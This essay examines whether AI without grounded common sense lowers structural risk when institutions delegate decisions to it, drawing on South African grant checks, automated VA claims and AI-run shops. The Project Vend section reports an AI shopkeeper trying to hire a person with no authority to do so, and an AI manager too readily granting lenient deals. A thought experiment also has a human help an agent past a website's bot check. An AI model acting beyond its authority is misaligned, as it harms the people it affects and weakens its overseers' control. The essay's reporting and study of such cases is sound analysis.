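# Ungrounded AI and the fragility of institutions that delegate decisions to it

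## Grounding, common sense and structural risk

In AI research, grounding is the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they represent. Some critics of AI catastrophe arguments hold that a system without a body lacks this connection, so it has no practical common sense and cannot be very dangerous. Other researchers study structural risk, which arises from how AI changes institutions and incentives rather than from any one accident or malicious user. Both subjects matter when a bank, a hospital or a welfare office hands decisions to software that lacks common sense. The critics may be right that this lack makes AI safer if institutions respond by trusting the software less, but it could make institutions more fragile if they hand over the decisions anyway.

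### A rejected grant application

South Africa pays people with little or no income a Social Relief of Distress grant of R370 a month, about US$23. In allAfrica's *Flawed SASSA Grant Algorithms Deepen Inequality and Violate Constitutional Rights* (2026), Busisiwe Kamolane-Kgadima and Blossom Matizirofa describe a hypothetical unemployed applicant whose aunt has just died. Friends and relatives send money for the funeral to the applicant's bank account. After the funeral, the applicant, who still has a household to feed, applies online for the grant and is rejected because of that money. A clerk who has helped arrange a funeral would see that the money was not income.

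The applicant is hypothetical, but the grant agency did apply this rule. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that the agency verified income through automated checks of bank accounts and government databases. One test was whether the applicant had received any deposit at all, which could include a loan or money held for someone else. Regulations of April 2022 made applications online-only and in many cases treated the automated verdict as definitive. Appeals were also online-only. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, which Gaffley attributes to the new process.

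In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the High Court in Pretoria held that the regulations created barriers that excluded eligible people. The judge also ruled that gifts and once-off payments must not count towards the income limit, according to allAfrica's *Government ordered to "progressively increase" the grant and income threshold*. *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. The challengers told that court that the database checks wrongly excluded 33% of applicants and that the agency rejected 99% of appeals, according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026). Both figures come from one side in a lawsuit, but if the first is roughly right, the second suggests that the appeals process mostly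 repeated the original mistakes.

This case is an imperfect example of AI without common sense. The checks look like fixed rules rather than a system that learns, although Gaffley points out that many AI decision-making systems are likely to incorporate automated processes of this kind. The strict test also saved the government billions of rands. The National Treasury told the appeal judges that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, so officials may have had a reason to keep the rule even if they knew it was crude.

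### Grounding, embodiment, common sense and brittleness

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his thought experiment, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each character leads only to other characters, so the learner never reaches the things they stand for. Harnad thought that the AI programs of his day, which manipulated words and logical expressions by explicit rules, had the same problem. Their symbols had meaning only because people read meaning into them. He called this meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024). Similarly, the number in the "deposit" field of a grant database stands for a deposit only because the official knows what a deposit is.

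Harnad believed the problem had a solution. He proposed tying the basic symbols to representations that are not symbols, either copies of sensory input or learned categories that pick out the stable features of objects. This set him apart from the philosopher John Searle, whose 1980 Chinese Room argument was about whether any computer could understand anything.

Large language models are a different sort of machine. They compute with vectors, long lists of numbers that training on text has adjusted, and scholars disagree on whether Harnad's problem carries over. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still treats text as ungrounded. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the problem does arise for vectors but that some models can overcome it. They first separate five things that writers call grounding:

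- referential grounding, the link between a representation and the thing it is about
- sensorimotor grounding, a link to perception and movement
- relational grounding, a word's ties to other words
- communicative grounding, the shared understanding that speakers build up in conversation
- epistemic grounding, a link to a store of facts

In their view, only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. They argue that models tuned with human feedback can have it, because the tuning puts them in the right causal and historical relation to the world. A body is neither necessary nor sufficient for this, and a model that has learned from images as well as text might still fail to refer to anything. They add that none of this shows that a model understands what it produces.

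Embodiment, which means having a body that senses and acts in the physical world, is one possible source of grounding. The body need not look human. FARSIGHT, a magazine about the future, counts self-driving cars and factory robots as embodied AI. Andrew Philippides, a professor of bio-robotics at the University of Sussex, told the magazine that a machine can also have "situatedness" without a body being important. By this he means that the machine is in an environment and aware of being there.

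Grounded common sense is practical knowledge of how ordinary situations work, which people are said to gain from living and acting in them. The term combines a claim about what someone knows with a claim about how they learned it. Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which studies the structure of lived experience, give the second claim its best support. They argue that a program needs a rule to pick out which facts matter, another to decide when the first applies, and so on without end. People, they say, avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, with needs and a task, so some facts stand out as relevant from the start. One reply is that people have written a great deal about ordinary life, so a system trained on that writing may well have learned who pays for funerals, and the grant applicant would not care how it learned this.

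A brittle system performs well on familiar cases and fails abruptly on unusual ones, so a tester can measure brittleness without a theory of meaning. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, a policy brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe modern machine learning as powerful in many ways but "profoundly fragile" in others, so that even advanced tools can fail unpredictably. Possible causes of brittleness include a lack of common sense and gaps in the training data. The South African check lacked common sense but was not brittle by this definition, because loans and family collections are everyday events and the rule got them wrong in the same way each time.

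### Structural risk

Analysts used to sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly with malicious intent, as when a forger makes fake videos. Accidents happen when a system behaves in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that went wrong. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which looks at how technology and the environment in which people make decisions shape each other.

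Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them. But on one prominent but still contested reading, the interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and so helped turn a crisis into a general war.

Their second example bears more directly on common sense. An Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, and commentators first blamed the "incredibly brittle" vision systems of such cars. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting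 the unit, and better perception would not have removed that pressure.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe call a risk structural if its level would stay about the same if any one person behaved differently. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong, which is a stricter condition. The Uber case may meet only the original condition, since the engineers plausibly did something wrong, but others under the same pressure might well have done it too. Real cases tend to mix malice, carelessness and bad incentives, so it is safer to speak of the structural part of a risk than to put whole events in one category.

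The problems with the South African grant were in large part structural. The software applied its rules, and replacing any one programmer or manager would have left the budget pressure, the regulations and the online-only appeal in place. But this was one agency in one country, and it was subject to a court. The worry about AI in general is that many institutions will adopt similar systems under similar pressures.

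### The argument that ungrounded AI lowers the risk

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the critics' main claim is right and AI systems without bodies lack grounded common sense. Call this the concession. It is narrower than it may sound, because a system could have no sense of how to behave at a funeral and still write excellent software. It is also compatible with Coelho Mollo and Millière's view of reference, because a system's words could refer to things in the world while its practical judgment remained poor.

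Delegation here means letting a system's output settle a decision, either formally or because nobody effectively reviews it. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) formally delegates some decisions on claims from bereaved families. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026), software can grant the benefit and write the letter with no human involved if a claim meets all the rules. Staff handle the claims it cannot grant. For disability claims, a different tool gathers the evidence into a summary and an employee decides, according to The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military. Jason Anderson, who used to rate such claims, called the tool "really hit or miss" and often had to find what it had missed. He was effectively reviewing its output, but a colleague who signed off the summary unread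 would have delegated the decision without any change in the official procedure.

Critics rarely spell out why missing common sense should make AI safer for society as a whole. Put in steps, the argument has four premises:

1. AI without grounded common sense is worse at consequential decisions.
2. Institutions give less authority to worse systems.
3. Errors in different institutions are mostly separate.
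4. People notice errors and correct them.

Therefore the concession lowers structural risk.

Premise 1 alone supports the opposite conclusion, since worse decisions do more harm. The argument works only if premise 2 outweighs it. For example, if an office makes 1,000 decisions and delegates half of them to a system with a 2% error rate, the system makes 10 bad decisions. A weaker system with a 4% error rate would make 8 if the office cut delegation to 200 decisions, but 16 if it cut delegation only to 400. (These figures are invented and leave out the mistakes people make on the rest.) When the error rate doubles, the office has to cut delegation by more than half to get fewer bad decisions from the system.

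If premises 3 and 4 hold, the remaining errors are small and short-lived. Premise 3 rules out correlated failure, meaning errors that occur together across institutions more often than independent errors would. The main threat to it is algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or very similar algorithms. Premise 4 is doubtful if people have a strong automation bias, a tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should make them question it.

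Agencies do hold back. Veterans Affairs had listed a program that would propose disability ratings for staff to approve, and a spokesman told The War Horse that the department had paused it indefinitely, though the article gives no reason. People also catch errors, as the South African litigants and the American auditors did, but it took too long. Veterans Affairs began automating the death claims in May 2020. VA OIG examined an estimated 8,100 automated decisions from September 2023 through August 2024 and found at least one legal or procedural defect in at least 8,000 of them. Most of the claims did deserve to succeed, and many defects were paperwork problems, such as an incomplete summary of the evidence. At least 2% of the decisions led to improper payments, worth at least $2.7 million. The auditors shared their preliminary findings in March 2025, but decisions from that September and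 October still contained similar errors. They also found that the department's quality checklist for automated claims was less rigorous than the one for claims handled by staff.

The next part tests premise 1 against current systems, and the one after it tests premise 2. The two parts on shared models test premise 3, and the part on unnoticed errors tests premise 4. A later part discusses whether gradual disempowerment ever depended on AI having bodies or common sense. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them.

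### A sceptic, and three critics who turn the argument round

The writer Venkatesh Rao argues in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* that talk of a hostile superintelligence makes sense only if there is something it is like to be the machine, as there is something it is like to be a bat. He thinks the most promising way to get such a machine is through situatedness, meaning that it has a boundary and a position in space and time, and embodiment, meaning that it is made of matter it cares about and tries to protect. Models like GPT-3 have neither. They learn from scraped internet data, which Rao calls a junk-heap that is not about the world in the way an infant's visual field is. He therefore compares a special fear of such models to a fear of ghosts.

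Rao accepts that AI carries what he calls normal engineering risks, such as a faulty software update that disables whole fleets of Teslas at once, or trading algorithms that lose billions. He thinks ordinary risk management can deal with these. But the Tesla example is already a small correlated failure, since one error appears in thousands of cars on the same day. The carmaker at least knows which cars have the update. Rao does not discuss in his essay whether ordinary risk management still works when the same flaw exists in many separate institutions and nobody is in charge of all of them.

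The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a view of machines at least as deflationary, but he was worried. In *The Singularity*, his 2015 essay for Edge, he dismissed the AI takeover as an urban legend and argued that it distracts from the nearer danger that people will cede authority to machines that are "basically clueless in almost all regards". This is hard to resist because each step makes sense on its own. Calculators beat pencil and paper, and satellite navigation beats most people's sense of direction. Once a diagnostic system proves more reliable than doctors, a doctor who overrules it risks a malpractice suit. Dennett saw nothing wrong with this so long as people keep the machines' limits in mind and do not lose their own skills. He doubted that people would keep those limits in mind, because they habitually credit machines with more understanding than the machines have. The loss of skills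 matters for premise 4, since people who have lost a skill are badly placed to notice when a machine gets it wrong.

Dennett's case depends on the machines being good at something. Nobody hands authority to a system that fails at everything, and premise 2 seems to hold for such a system. The premise is weaker for a system that performs excellently on the cases people check and very badly on the ones they don't, because the institution sees the excellent results first. The system described in the concession could easily perform this way.

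In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this worry "MAI risk", the risk from mediocre AI that is unreliable but widely deployed. He did not think language models were leading to superintelligence, but he thought they could be dangerous without it. He wrote that the critical variable is often power, not intelligence, and that power often depends on access, since one fool with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. As evidence that access was spreading regardless of quality, he cited the start-up Adept, which had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software tool. That is better evidence of investors' interest than of institutions delegating decisions. Most of his scenarios, such as fraud and mass propaganda, also involve misuse rather than structural risk. Rao grants that a model with an incoherent picture of reality might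 be dangerous, but likens it to a disturbed person attacking a passer-by with a brick. Marcus's point about access still weakens that comparison, which holds only while the model has no more power to do harm than that person.

Josh Bongard, a roboticist at the University of Vermont, considers AI's lack of a body a hazard in itself. "Without embodiment, AI is unsafe," he told FARSIGHT. He thinks a machine must push against the world and feel it push back before it can understand cause and effect very well, and that a machine with no sense of its own fragility has nothing at stake and will reach wrong conclusions. He wants embodied AI developed as fast as possible. Even if he is right about the machine, its wrong conclusions hurt people only when someone acts on them, so his argument also depends on institutions delegating decisions to AI.

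Bongard, Dennett and Marcus therefore share premise 1 with the critics who find ungrounded AI reassuring, but disagree with those critics about what people will do with a bad decision-maker. None of the three tested the premise. Dennett was writing about IBM's Watson and Marcus about GPT-4, and institutions now delegate decisions to much more capable systems than either.

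## What AI systems without bodies still get wrong

Premise 1 of the risk-lowering argument is that AI without grounded common sense makes worse consequential decisions. Whether that is true depends on what "lacks grounding" means, and it may mean any of three things. The system may have no sensorimotor experience, such as lifting a cup or burning a hand. It may have no access to the facts of the case it is deciding. Or it may have no stake in the outcome and never learn what happened. A human official in a distant capital has a body but can still lack the facts and the feedback.

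### Missing experience, missing facts and missing feedback

A café in Stockholm provides an example of each. Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that lets AI agents run real businesses, opened it in April 2026. Human baristas make the coffee, and an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, handles almost everything else, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026).

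Early on, Mona ordered 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode (Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). The order was a mistake about this particular kitchen, and an equipment list or a camera on the wall could have prevented it. The oven suggestion looks more like missing experience, since a camera can show that there is an oven but not what it does to an egg. Even so, many cooks know that eggs can explode only from reading about it.

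Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins for a café with a handful of employees. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suspected that the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once, was the cause. Once an old order dropped out of the window, Mona had no trace of it. A human manager would have had boxes of gloves in the way and perhaps an angry call from the owner. A database of past orders would supply the missing feedback, but Mona would still have nothing to lose by ordering too much.

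These gaps affect some institutions more than others. A welfare office works mostly from forms and records, so a system's lack of physical experience matters little there, but it matters a lot if the system cannot tell that a deposit was money for a funeral. In the South African grant case, a call to the applicant before the rejection could have settled the matter, while another database check would probably have found the same deposit. Calling a number of rejected applicants some weeks later would have shown the agency how often its rule was wrong.

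An AI system's lack of a stake in the outcome is harder to fix, though a salaried clerk does not go hungry when an application fails either. But the clerk has a supervisor, a reputation and some chance of meeting the applicant, and an institution that replaces the clerk with an AI system has to find substitutes for these.

### The case for grounding without a body

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system doesn't need a body for its words to refer to things. Ma and Narayanan (2026) make a similar claim about intelligence as a whole in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define grounding as a consistent, causal link between symbols and a reality outside them, and an agent as anything that senses and acts on an environment in a continuous loop, even if that environment is entirely digital.

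They take five established definitions of intelligence and look for properties that would together satisfy all of them. They arrive at four:

- motivation, which requires ranking some states as better than others
- prediction of future signals
- an understanding of causality
- learning from experience

In their view, prediction needs no grounding, since language models learned to continue human text from its statistics alone. Motivation does need grounding, because a system that only tracks which symbols follow which has no reason to prefer one state to another. To understand causality, an agent has to act, observe what changes and act again, in an environment with stable rules. To learn from experience, it needs a way to value outcomes and a way to find better ones. Programs that mastered chess and Go by trial and error had both without having bodies. Motivation, understanding causality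 and learning from experience therefore need grounding, but none of the four properties requires a body.

Ma and Narayanan then imagine a language model that runs on a server, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and browses the internet. A cooperative human sets the goal, answers questions and carries out direct instructions, such as getting past a website's bot check, but contributes no ideas. To make a certain amount of money by a deadline, the agent might sell code fixes, build small paid software tools, compare the returns and expand whatever pays best. They argue that an optimal version could do arbitrarily complex tasks as well as the human assisting it could.

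If the four properties are enough for intelligence, the conclusion about bodies follows, though Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to a different conclusion. Their reply to the objection about physical intuition matters more for institutions. They grant that a body may be the only practical way to acquire such intuition, but say that a digital agent can do without it because intelligence is mastery of the agent's environment. A benefits system's environment is a database, which does not contain the applicants themselves. The system could master the database, clearing every claim quickly and in line with the records, and still reject the bereaved applicant. By Ma and Narayanan's standard, that system has weak links to the reality its records describe, and strengthening them with better information would cost less than doing so with a body.

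### The "body gap"

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), neuroscientists and AI researchers from UCLA, the University of Southern California and Google DeepMind, put much more weight on the body. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* distinguishes external embodiment, which is interaction with the world, from internal embodiment, which is the continuous monitoring of one's own states, such as hunger or temperature. When someone at dinner asks where the salt is, a human listener draws on a sense of where their own body is, what a hand can do with a salt shaker and what the speaker wants. Kadambi and colleagues think current models have nothing comparable, and that engineers have worked on external embodiment and neglected internal embodiment. UCLA Health later announced a paper in *Neuron* in which Kadambi's team makes the same argument, and The Debrief's *The Body Gap* presented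 that paper as a warning about safety.

Kadambi and colleagues' most concrete evidence comes from point-light displays, in which about a dozen dots mark the joints of a human body. People see a person at once, but Gemini 2.0 described a constellation. Later Gemini models did much better, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro all failed when the image was rotated by 20 degrees. Adding a camera would not fix this failure, because the models already had the image. But the models improved between versions without acquiring bodies, and Kadambi and colleagues themselves expect more training and better architectures to deal with such limitations. The displays are therefore better evidence of a weakness in 2025 models than of a need for a body.

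The safety argument, as senior author Marco Iacoboni told The Debrief, is that a system without internal costs has "no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, resist manipulation, or behave consistently". In support, the preprint cites experiments in which simple learning agents helped one another only when the researchers had linked their internal states. These results are suggestive, but people are often overconfident despite having bodies. Kadambi and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet given language models internal embodiment in the biological sense, so its effect on them is unknown.

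The proposed remedies also need less of a body than the name suggests. Kadambi and colleagues would give models variables that represent energy or heat stress and test whether a model keeps them within limits even when this conflicts with its task. Ma and Narayanan could accept most of this, because they regard survival as one difficult goal among others and think a rich enough digital environment could pose equally difficult ones.

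Language models have also operated robots, despite having no bodies of their own. In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, working alone, got stuck trying to connect to a robot dog. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that less than a year later Claude Opus 4.7, also working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team at every task the human participants had completed. Those participants were not robotics experts, and the report adds that language models are far from having solved robotics.

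### Trick questions about ordinary life

In February 2026 a question about washing a car became a popular test of common sense. The car wash is 50 metres away, and the model has to say whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces the question to a Mastodon user who tried it on four chatbots. All four recommended walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

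Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to each model ten times for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Five models chose to drive every time, and 33 never did. The wrong answers were all much the same, with remarks about fuel and the short distance, which will matter for premise 3. Of 10,000 people given the same choice, 71.5% chose to drive, so the best models did better than the average person and most did far worse. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 still chose to walk and 12 chose to drive. Both polls predate the models released in autumn 2026.

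*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models with downloadable weights leaned towards each answer, and six favoured walking. Hiding the distance shifted every model towards driving. The stated distance seems to have caused the failure by keeping the models from using information they could otherwise use.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, found the same pattern on a larger scale. They wrote 1,145 requests that hide an impossible step among numbers and procedures, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or filling an electric car at a petrol station. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The team selected questions that made a model fail, so this result doesn't show how often models fail in everyday use. They then retested cases where four of the models had noticed the problem but complied anyway.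 When asked about the underlying fact without the distracting task, each of the four got more than 90% of these cases right.

In most of those cases the model could state the relevant fact but failed to apply it, which counts against the view that a model must have handled a spoon to know what a spoon can carry. An institution gets the same bad decision either way, but the problem is much easier to fix if the model already has the knowledge. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a short instruction to check first whether the task was feasible raised scores substantially.

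Such repairs can also be brittle. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested a reasoning prompt that led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to the right answer on the car wash question in all 100 trials. The same prompt inside the longer instructions of a working product succeeded in none of 20 trials in one version and 6 of 20 in another. An institution's system is likely to have long instructions too, so a fix that works in a test may fail in use.

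On a broader test, the gap between people and models has almost closed. SimpleBench has over 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, and some trick questions. In mid-November 2026, its site listed Claude Fable as the top model with 81.9%, against 83.7% for people. The human figure comes from nine participants who, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, answered only some of the questions, so a difference of less than two points means very little.

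### Checkable and open-ended tasks

The idea that systems without bodies are mediocre has become harder to defend where answers can be checked. Matt von Hippel, a former physicist, challenged AI companies to do a calculation in his old field that he expected to be beyond them. He chose a calculation because its difficulty seemed clear, whereas nobody can tell in advance how hard a new mathematical idea will be to find. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, von Hippel (2026) reports that Claude did it within about a month. He adds that AI's progress in mathematics in September 2026 alone had probably changed many people's minds.

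In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (not the Narayanan who wrote with Ma) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. A task is verifiable if there is an easy and reliable way to tell a right answer from a wrong one, as a proof checker does for a formal proof. Developers can then train a model by letting it make huge numbers of attempts and rewarding the ones that pass, and the system in use can discard its failures before anyone relies on them. A decision about who deserves a grant has no such test, or has one only months later when someone appeals.

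Missing feedback can explain much of this gap. A proof checker gives a system immediate, error-free feedback on whether it has succeeded, which most human officials never get on their decisions.

### Shops run by AI

Anthropic and Andon Labs tested AI on an open-ended task, running a shop in Anthropic's offices. In the first phase, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius lost money over time and sold tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used newer models and better tools. Claudius could always see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic lists the required procedures among the most effective changes, and they worked by supplying facts that Claudius had previously guessed.

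Other mistakes persisted. Claudius and its AI manager were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. The AI manager was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that the manager ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, which is a small example of the problem behind premise 3.

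Anthropic suspects that many of these problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, those problems came from what the developers rewarded, and a model trained the same way but given a robot body might be just as easy to talk into a discount.

Within a year of the first vending machine, Andon Labs had expanded to whole shops and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The AI manager of its San Francisco shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Mona had similar trouble with the gloves, and better records would help with both problems.

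Mona was good at the paperwork. Landymore reports that it arranged the café's electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor seating. But the business is doing badly. According to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026), the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and on many of those days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. New cafés often lose money under human owners too, so this is weak evidence about common sense. However, the cost of running Mona conflicts with the assumption in Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment that computation is practically free.

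### How much of the concession is still true

The concession is true by definition if it means only that AI systems without bodies have never lived in the world, but that matters less for their decisions than the critics supposed. The best models roughly match people on SimpleBench, and models that fail on everyday questions can often state the fact they failed to use. Missing bodily experience probably still matters in work that involves objects and people's movements. A care home, for example, has reason to be wary of a fall-detection model that can miss a human figure when the picture is tilted.

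Missing local facts still often cause errors, but which facts are missing depends as much on how an institution sets up the system as on the model. Two offices could buy the same system, connect it to different records and get very different decisions. The concession is strongest for feedback and stakes. Project Vend improved once Claudius could see its costs, but a benefits system normally gets no signal when it wrongly turns someone away. Even when there is a signal, somebody has to act on it, and Veterans Affairs was slow to do so with its death claims.

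Premise 1 is therefore false for many checkable tasks, where systems without bodies now outperform experts. It is still plausible for open-ended decisions that depend on facts outside the record and give no clear feedback, as many decisions about grants, hiring and medical care do. But an institution that compares systems before buying one will mostly see their results on checkable tasks, because scoring a test requires an answer key.

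## Whether institutions withhold authority from unreliable AI

Premise 2 of the risk-lowering argument is that institutions give less authority to worse systems. Test scores can mislead a buyer about how well a system makes open-ended decisions, but a buyer also has to consider that patients can sue a hospital, regulators can ground an airline, and doctors may refuse to use a tool that their peers don't trust. If pressures like these are strong enough, AI without common sense will mostly stay in jobs where it can do little damage.

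### The case that institutions hold back

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the adoption of AI products, and expect adoption to take decades because organisations change slowly. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners had rearranged whole factories around the production line.

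Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. Their earlier work listed about 50 uses of machine learning that predict what people will do to inform decisions about them, such as predicting criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most used simple, decades-old statistical formulas, and none used transformers, the design behind today's language models. They attribute much of this lag to safety, because complex models are hard to test for every situation that will arise. Regulation slows adoption further. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and aviation regulators have held AI to the industry's existing safety standards.

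Their most direct defence of premise 2 is a reply to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips seizes all the world's resources to do it. They say a system would have to prove itself on less important work before anyone gave it such power, and a system that "lacks common sense would fail these earlier tests". If a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owner would shut it down.

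Narayanan and Kapoor also think that markets punish carelessness. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been cautious and has the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used the same Uber unit to show how competition pushes engineers into taking risks. The two readings are compatible, since the competitive pressure came before the penalty, which followed a pedestrian's death. But a car crash is hard to hide and easy to trace to a company. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media has gone differently, because it is very hard to trace a social harm to a particular recommendation algorithm.

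One of their own examples also shows how a bad system can pass the earlier tests. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. It therefore looked accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, Epic claimed an accuracy of 76% to 83%, while the first full independent study found 63%, on a scale where guessing would score about 50%. By then many hospitals were using the tool, and Epic had paid some of them up to $1 million each to adopt it.

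The list of 50 uses has a similar problem as evidence. It shows that complex methods spread slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor also say these uses of prediction have proliferated. Institutions were already letting simple formulas influence serious decisions about people, and a simple formula can have as little common sense as a language model, or less.

### How much businesses use AI

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the speed of adoption would be important to track. The best American figures come from a Census Bureau survey that asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in any business function. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% said they had, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the latest figure is 25.0% and that 28.2% expect to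 use AI within six months. Use is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses had predicted six months earlier.

Large firms are more likely to use AI. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Comparisons with figures from before November 2025 are unreliable because the Census Bureau broadened its question that month. It reworded the question again in October 2026, when an executive order led it to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI.

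Some reports give much higher numbers. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) puts the share of businesses that paid for AI in September 2026 at more than half. But that figure comes from Ramp, a payments company, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) points out that it covers only the businesses in Ramp's data.

All these figures count a firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot the same as one that lets AI reject loan applications. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, used a supplement to the Census survey to find out how firms use AI. Of the firms that used it, 57% did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds used it to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data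 on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, and nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years.

This looks much more like the slow, shallow adoption Narayanan and Kapoor describe than a rush to hand over decisions. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still held that the pace of AI's effects depends more on human and organisational change than on capability.

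Two findings fit their account less well. Health care has strict rules and expensive lawsuits, yet 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI in early autumn 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Much of that use may be in billing and scheduling, where mistakes don't harm anyone's health. Bonney and colleagues also found workers using AI in firms that had not adopted it. An employee who pastes a case file into a chatbot and copies the answer has delegated the decision, and managers can hardly restrict AI use they don't know about.

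### How authority outruns competence

An institution can give an unreliable system too much authority without anyone deciding to do so. This often begins with the purchase, when the buyer can compare prices and test scores but has seen few of the rare cases. If a system makes a serious mistake in one case out of 500, a trial on 100 cases has about an 82% chance of showing none, but an office that then uses it for 100,000 cases a year will have about 200. Tests also tend to cover the wrong work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but Narayanan and Kapoor observe that the exam rewards recall of the law and that preparing a legal filing, where reasonable lawyers disagree, is much harder to score.

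Once the system is running, the institution gets the savings and other people suffer most of the harm from its mistakes. Suppose the system saves *s* per case, makes a mistake in a fraction *e* of cases and does harm *h* with each mistake. Society benefits only if *s* is greater than *e* × *h*. But if the institution bears only a share *f* of the harm, through compensation, staff time or bad publicity, it benefits whenever *s* is greater than *f* × *e* × *h*.

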